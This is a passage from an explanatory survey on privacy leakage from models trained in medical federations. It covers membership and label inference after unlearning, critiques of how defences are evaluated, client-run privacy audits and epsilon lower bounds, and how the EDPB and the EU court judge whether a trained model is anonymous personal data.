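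An attacker may be able to infer the labels of removed data without having the records themselves. In *Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied a server that compares the weights before and after a removal, estimates the training signal that would explain the difference, and finds the labels most likely to produce that signal. In a medical model, the label could be a diagnosis. When the clients had similar data, the attack identified the labels every time if a whole client or class had been removed. If a client removed only 1% of its data, the success rate was between 62% and 93%.

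In *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning*, Zhou and Zhu (2025) used the same kind of comparison to reconstruct features of the removed data. Two defences they explored reduced the model's performance. In Wang and colleagues' work, the server also had access to individual clients' models, so a former client with only the two shared models would probably do worse.

Patients whose records stay in the data also face a risk. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) finds that access to both models makes the remaining records easier to identify. The attack worked better after full retraining than after approximate removal, probably because approximate methods disturb the remaining data more. Full retraining, the most reliable way to remove Maria's data, can therefore increase the exposure of other patients.

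Unlearning also doesn't change copies of the model that are already in circulation, so it protects Maria only from people who receive the model afterwards. The server can ask the hospitals to install the new model and delete all earlier versions, but it cannot confirm that no backup survives. Anyone who keeps an old copy can still attack Maria's record in it, and if they also have the new model, they can compare the two.

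### Weak attacks and average records

Aerni and colleagues make three criticisms of how researchers test these defences. The tests average their results over all records, which hides the people at greatest risk. They use attacks that are old or not adapted to the defence. They also compare the defence with a version of differential privacy that is much less accurate than it could be.

Their own protocol focuses on the worst cases. They added 500 canaries to CIFAR-10 and trained 64 models for each defence, with each canary in the training data of half the models. They chose canaries to suit the defence, such as mislabelled images for most methods, duplicates for SELENA and images from another dataset for self-supervised learning. The measured leakage of the five defences rose by factors ranging from two to more than 50. Data-free distillation had looked like one of the most private methods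 when leakage was averaged over all images, but it ranked second to last on the canaries.

They then trained models using the clipping and noise of differential privacy, but added so little noise that epsilon was in the thousands and the formal guarantee was worthless. At 88% accuracy, this simple baseline leaked about a tenth as much on its most exposed canaries as HAMP, the best of the five. They tested only one image dataset, and even the baseline gave little protection when they raised its accuracy to around 92%.

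The main reply comes from researchers who think membership inference itself is overrated. The critical review by Jebreel and colleagues sets five conditions for a real threat, including that the target model does not overfit, that the attack is at least 95% precise when one candidate in ten is a member, and that the attack is feasible with reasonable resources. It concludes that no established attack meets all five on realistic data and models, and that developers therefore sacrifice accuracy for defences they do not need.

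This is a fair objection to headline figures from badly overfitted models, and the regularisation results support it, but some of the conditions are questionable. The review counts a model as not overfitted if its accuracy on training and new records differs by no more than ten points. The standard CIFAR-10 model in Jebreel and Sánchez's own experiments meets this condition, with a gap of about six points, yet LiRA identified 10.3% of its members. The model's loss was 71 times higher on new images than on training images, which the accuracy gap does not show. The review also treats any attack that needs two or more extra models as resource-intensive. That may be true for an outsider, but it may be much less true for a hospital that already has the data and the training software.

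Jebreel and Sánchez tested models that were both pre-trained and well regularised, but averaged their results over members. Aerni and colleagues measured leakage for the most exposed records without testing that combination of measures. Running the canary test on pre-trained, well-regularised models would show whether regularisation that adds little computation protects someone like Maria or only the typical patient. Jälkö and colleagues add that even a strict threshold can mislead when researchers pool everyone's scores, because the false-positive rate then differs from person to person. The simplest form of their proposed correction needs no extra computation.

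In newer work, Bai and colleagues followed some of this advice. They tested their coalition against seven attacks, including versions adapted to the defence, and compared it with a well-tuned form of differential privacy. They did not plant canaries, so the risk to the most exposed records is still unknown.

| Measure | Attack it addresses | Does it still work once the weights are out? |
|---|---|---|
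| Early stopping and regularisation | Membership inference | Yes, but unusual records can stay exposed |
| Removing duplicates | Extraction and membership inference for repeated records | Yes |
| Stripping identifiers | Linking extracted text to a person | Yes, unless other details identify the person |
| Distillation | Membership inference | Partly, if the attacker never had the teacher |
| Cooperative training | Membership inference during training | Probably, but untested on the final model alone |
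| Rounding or hiding scores | Membership inference from probabilities | No |
| Limiting queries | Attacks that need many queries | No |
| Keeping the weights private | White-box attacks and unlimited queries | No, and clients have the weights from the start |
| Retraining without the data | All attacks on the removed records | Only in new copies |
| Approximate unlearning | All attacks on the removed records | Only in new copies, where traces may remain |

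## Audits before release and the legal test of anonymity

A privacy audit measures how much a model leaks by attacking it with records already known to be in or out of its training data. The ten hospitals could audit the chemotherapy model before giving it to outside clinics. A developer with pooled data can hold back some patients at random and compare them with the rest, but in a federation each hospital knows only which of its own patients it used, and the server has no patient records.

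The audit may also mislabel a patient whom one hospital holds back. If Maria's hospital leaves her out but another hospital trains on her scans, the audit will count her as a non-member even though the model has learned from her data. It will then underestimate the leak. The hospitals can't find such overlaps without comparing patient lists.

*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) describes two more obstacles to auditing. Federated training can take days or weeks, so an auditor cannot repeat it hundreds of times, and the auditor often has no data resembling the clients'.

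### Each client tests its own records

One solution is for every client to attack the final model with its own records. Malpetti, Berchtold and colleagues (2026), in *FPLIER*, built this into a federated method that finds patterns of gene activity shared by many people. The final model can approximately reconstruct a person's gene activity from these patterns. The audit works as follows:

1. Before training, each client sets aside a random tenth of its records and tells nobody which ones.
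2. The clients train the model together on the rest, using secure aggregation.
3. Each client reconstructs its private records with the final model and measures how well each reconstruction matches the original.
4. It calculates an AUC, which is above 0.5 if the model reconstructs training records better than the ones set aside.
5. A client that finds the risk unacceptable can block the release and leave the consortium.

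Because each client compares records from a single source, the attack cannot succeed just by recognising which hospital a record came from.

Malpetti and colleagues simulated two consortia, one with three groups of kidney cancer patients and the other with four groups of leukaemia or sepsis patients. The leak depended mainly on the ratio of records to genes. With far fewer records than genes, the patterns can fit the training records unusually closely, and the attack on the final model did much better than guessing. Adding public records or dropping genes generally brought the attack's score closer to 0.5, the score for guessing. Even with every public record added, the kidney consortium had too few records to outnumber all 18,113 genes, but 2,322 records were enough to outnumber the 2,000 most variable genes.

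But the AUC barely changed for two of the four clients in the other consortium, no matter how much public data the researchers added. A different random split gave the same result. The researchers suspect the model fits some kinds of patients better than others, but they have not confirmed this.

Small clients cannot measure their risk well this way. The smallest had 83 records, so it set aside about eight as non-members. With so few, an attack no better than random guessing could easily produce an AUC anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The attack also uses no reference models, so a stronger attack might succeed when this one fails. Blocking the release protects patients only from outsiders, because every client already has the model.

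### Auditing during training

In *Efficient Privacy Auditing in Federated Learning*, Chang, Edwards and colleagues (2024) designed an audit that a client can run in every round, so that it can leave before training ends. Each round, the client measures the shared model's confidence on each of its records, then fits a straight line through each record's values. The line tends to rise faster for training records than for records held back from training. For example, confidences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 over three rounds give a slope of 0.3 per round. The extra computation takes about half as long as the client's own training.

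The table compares this audit with a loss attack on the final model alone, in federations of four clients. Random guessing would find 2% of members.

| Data | Accuracy on training and new records | AUC, final model only | Members found at 2% false positives, final model only | Same, using every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100% and 34% | 0.93 | 15.3% | 49.6% |
| Skin photographs | 100% and 25% | 0.90 | 8.8% | 19.0% |
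| Texas hospital discharges | 99% and 43% | 0.80 | 1.8% | 34.1% |
| Retinal images | 100% and 82% | 0.64 | 0% | 6.4% |
| Pneumonia images | 100% and 91% | 0.54 | 0% | 4.8% |
| Kidney scans | 100% and 96% | 0.57 | 0% | 2.4% |

The final-model figures add to the evidence that averaging leaves a membership signal, although the models with the highest AUCs were badly overfitted. Every client receives the earlier versions of the model, so the last column better shows what a partner hospital could learn. The column overstates what a clinic with only the final model could learn from this attack.

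Here, too, a client needs enough records held back from training to set the audit's threshold. On CIFAR-10, an audit with 500 such records found 5.5% of members at a 0.5% false-positive rate. With 100, it found 0.5%, which is no better than guessing. A small hospital with so few held-back records could therefore wrongly conclude that its patients were safe.

A client can also train reference models, but its own data may not represent the whole federation. Chang and colleagues address this by training the reference models partly to imitate the shared model's outputs. This improved the audit in most of their tests but required much more computation.

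### From an attack to a lower bound on epsilon

By rearranging the limit that differential privacy places on attacks, an auditor can turn the measured rates into a lower bound on epsilon:

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\text{true-positive rate}-\delta}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

Suppose an audit flags 100 of 1,000 members and 10 of 1,000 non-members. With a negligible delta, the ratio of these rates is 10, so epsilon appears to be at least 2.3. But the attack may have succeeded partly by chance, so auditors replace each rate with the plausible value least favourable to the attack. *UniAud* (2025) describes the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to do this. Here it lowers the true-positive rate to 8.2% and raises the false-positive rate to 1.8%, which gives an epsilon of at least 1.5, so the hospitals could not truthfully claim an epsilon of 1.

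The number of records also limits how large a leak the audit can detect. If a hospital holds back 100 patients and the attack flags none of them, the false-positive rate could still be 3%. Even an attack that finds every member would then prove only that epsilon is at least about 3.5.

Exposure scores from planted text, known as canaries, can also be converted into a lower bound on epsilon. Jagielski (2023) shows in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that epsilon is at least $\ln 2 \times (\text{median exposure} - 1)$, before allowing for sampling error. A median exposure of 6 gives a bound of about 3.5. If each canary appeared ten times in the training data, the bound for a single copy is a tenth of that, or about 0.35.

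### Many coin flips in one training run

The example with 2,000 patients treats their results as independent, but they all come from the same model. Auditors traditionally solve this by training hundreds of models, some with a given record and some without it. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) proved that one model can be enough if the auditor flips a separate coin for each test record to decide whether to include it in the training data.

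After training, the auditor guesses the result of each coin flip and may skip uncertain ones. If delta is 0, the chance of a correct guess is at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, the same limit as for the AUC. If 900 of 1,000 guesses are correct, epsilon must be at least about 2.0, after allowing for lucky guesses.

Hospitals could use this method without sharing records. Each would flip a coin for each of a chosen set of patients to decide whether to include them in training, run its own test on the final model, and report only how many guesses it made and how many were right. About half of the chosen patients would therefore stay out of training. The hospitals would also need to include or exclude all of a patient's records together, as in patient-level scoring.

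The lower bound is valid but often well below the true epsilon. In an idealised example from Steinke and colleagues, the true epsilon was 4.38 and the best bound was 2.68. When they audited image classifiers with formal epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they got lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. In these tests the auditor saw every training step and could insert artificial updates. An auditor who could add only ordinary images and see only the final model got weaker bounds, which weakened further as the researchers added more training data. This second auditor's situation is closer to an outside clinic's. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) studies why one-run audits can fall short of the true epsilon even with plenty of data.

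### Canaries made for federated learning

Andrew and colleagues avoid the need for real non-members by adding artificial clients, called canaries, to the federation. Whenever a canary takes part, it sends the server an update in its own random direction. In a model with millions of weights, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the final model should not align with the direction of a canary that took no part. The auditor can use a formula to calculate how much alignment to expect by chance, then compare this with the model's alignment with the canaries that did take part.

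The researchers trained a next-word model on Stack Overflow posts from 341,000 simulated users and added 1,000 canary clients. Each client took part in only one of 2,048 rounds.

| Formal epsilon | Estimated epsilon, attacker sees every round | Estimated epsilon, final model only | Lower bound with 95% confidence, final model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clipping without noise) | 45,800 | 4.60 | 2.88 |
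| 300 | 382 | 1.97 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 89 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

Someone with only the final model learned far less about these canaries than someone who saw every round, and a little noise reduced the leak further. But the leakage estimates rose sharply when the same canaries took part several times, as hospitals do. Andrew and colleagues stress that their estimate is not a formal limit on leakage, because another attack might reveal more. A federation of ten hospitals cannot add 1,000 canary clients, so it would have to plant canary records within each hospital's data.

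*CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) uses a crafted record, called a canary, instead of an artificial update. A client simulates the other clients with public data, then alters an image or a piece of text until training on it would produce an update perpendicular to theirs. The client adds this canary to about half of 100 mock rounds, which leave the model unchanged, and tries to detect it in each round's noisy total. The researchers convert the detection error rates into an estimate of epsilon for a single round of training, then combine these estimates over the whole training run. For a model trained on photographs of celebrities with a formal epsilon of 50, they measured about 6.

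CANIFE measures what the combined updates reveal during training, so it cannot show how much of the canary remains in the final model. With 100 mock rounds, the largest epsilon it can measure for one round is 3.89. Andrew and colleagues also object that its method of combining rounds assumes the server selects clients independently at random, which real federations cannot do.

### When only one hospital's patients are exposed

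Suppose nine hospitals find an AUC near 0.5 and the tenth, a children's hospital, finds 0.8. The average is 0.53, so hospitals that relied on it would probably release the model. Chang and colleagues found that risk varied more between clients when their data differed, even though the average risk fell.

Malpetti and colleagues let any client block the release. This protects the exposed patients, whose hospital has the clearest duty towards them, but it also lets one hospital withhold a useful model from everyone else's patients. False alarms are also a problem, because if each of ten hospitals independently has a 5% chance of raising one, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

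Before training, the hospitals could reduce these conflicts by agreeing on which attack to run, how many patients to hold back and what result would stop a release. If the audit then raised an alarm, someone with no stake in the release could run a second one with new held-back patients. If the second audit confirmed the result, the hospitals could retrain with more noise or without the children's hospital. If that hospital only withdrew, its patients would still influence the finished model, and removing their influence would require unlearning. Deciding on release by majority vote seems hard to justify, because the hospitals voting for it would be accepting a risk on behalf of another hospital's patients.

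### When a trained model counts as personal data

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to information about an identified or identifiable person but not to anonymous information. If the chemotherapy model is anonymous, a clinic can hold it without holding personal data about Maria. Otherwise the clinic needs a legal basis for using it, and the GDPR restricts health data especially tightly.

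The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explained how to decide in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in the weights. Regulators have to judge each model separately. For a model to be anonymous, two things must both be very unlikely (the EDPB's word is "insignificant"):

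- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, even if the result is only probable;
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people. The EDPB says membership inference may be possible in realistic scenarios. According to the law firm CMS, in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, the assessment should also allow for unintended reuse or disclosure of the model. The hospitals therefore cannot rely on every clinic to keep the weights secret.

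The developer has to document its case that the model is anonymous. The EDPB's examples of relevant evidence include steps to limit the personal data collected for training, make people in the data harder to identify, prevent extraction, and test the model against the latest attacks. The list is neither complete nor compulsory. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains that regulators should also consider older EU guidance on anonymisation, which covers whether someone could single out a person or link records about them. *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, from the professional association IAPP, recommends that organisations set up a standard procedure for this assessment.

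Whether the model contains personal data also matters if the hospitals trained it unlawfully. If it does, regulators should ask whether a clinic that uses the model checked how the hospitals developed it. If the hospitals can show that using the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its use, and the earlier breach should not affect that use. The GDPR would still cover any new patient records that the clinic enters.

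### Personal data for one holder but not another

An EU banking authority sent the consultancy Deloitte pseudonymised data, which had direct identifiers such as names removed, without telling the people concerned. In September 2025, the EU's highest court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for every holder, because some recipients may have no realistic way to identify anyone (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*). But the authority's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on whether the authority itself could identify them, not on whether Deloitte could.

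The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the regulation defines personal data the same way the GDPR does. The court did not consider AI models. By analogy, though, the chemotherapy model could be personal data for a partner hospital, which has similar records and can train reference models, but not for a clinic that sees only predicted labels. Maria's hospital might still have to tell her that clinics will receive the model.

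In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data to take a similar approach, under which the same data can be personal for one holder but not for another. The change would take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it. British guidance from the CDEI contains no comparable test.

### What an audit can prove to a regulator

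The legal test requires evidence that identification is very unlikely, while an audit produces a lower bound on leakage. An audit can therefore disprove a claim of anonymity if an attack succeeds, but can only support the claim otherwise. Differential privacy gives an upper bound, which is closer to the evidence the law requires, but the EDPB's general test does not specify how low epsilon must be.

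The same audit result can also mean different things in law, depending on how far the attacker has already narrowed the list of candidates. Suppose the hospitals trained on 10,000 patients, and an attack finds 2% of them at a 0.1% false-positive rate. If an insurer screens a million people, including all 10,000 patients, about one in six of its flags would be correct. For a former partner that has narrowed the search to 20,000 eligible patients, again including all 10,000, the figure would be 95%. A regulator would have to decide which of these attackers is reasonably likely.

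Most audits measure only membership, which is just part of the legal test, so the developers of a language model trained on clinical letters would also need to test for extraction. The EDPB's test covers only people in the training data, so an inference about Maria's sister would not affect whether the model counts as anonymous.

Audits also go out of date as attacks improve, while the weights stay the same. Before release, the hospitals can respond to a new attack by retraining the model, but afterwards old copies may stay in circulation.
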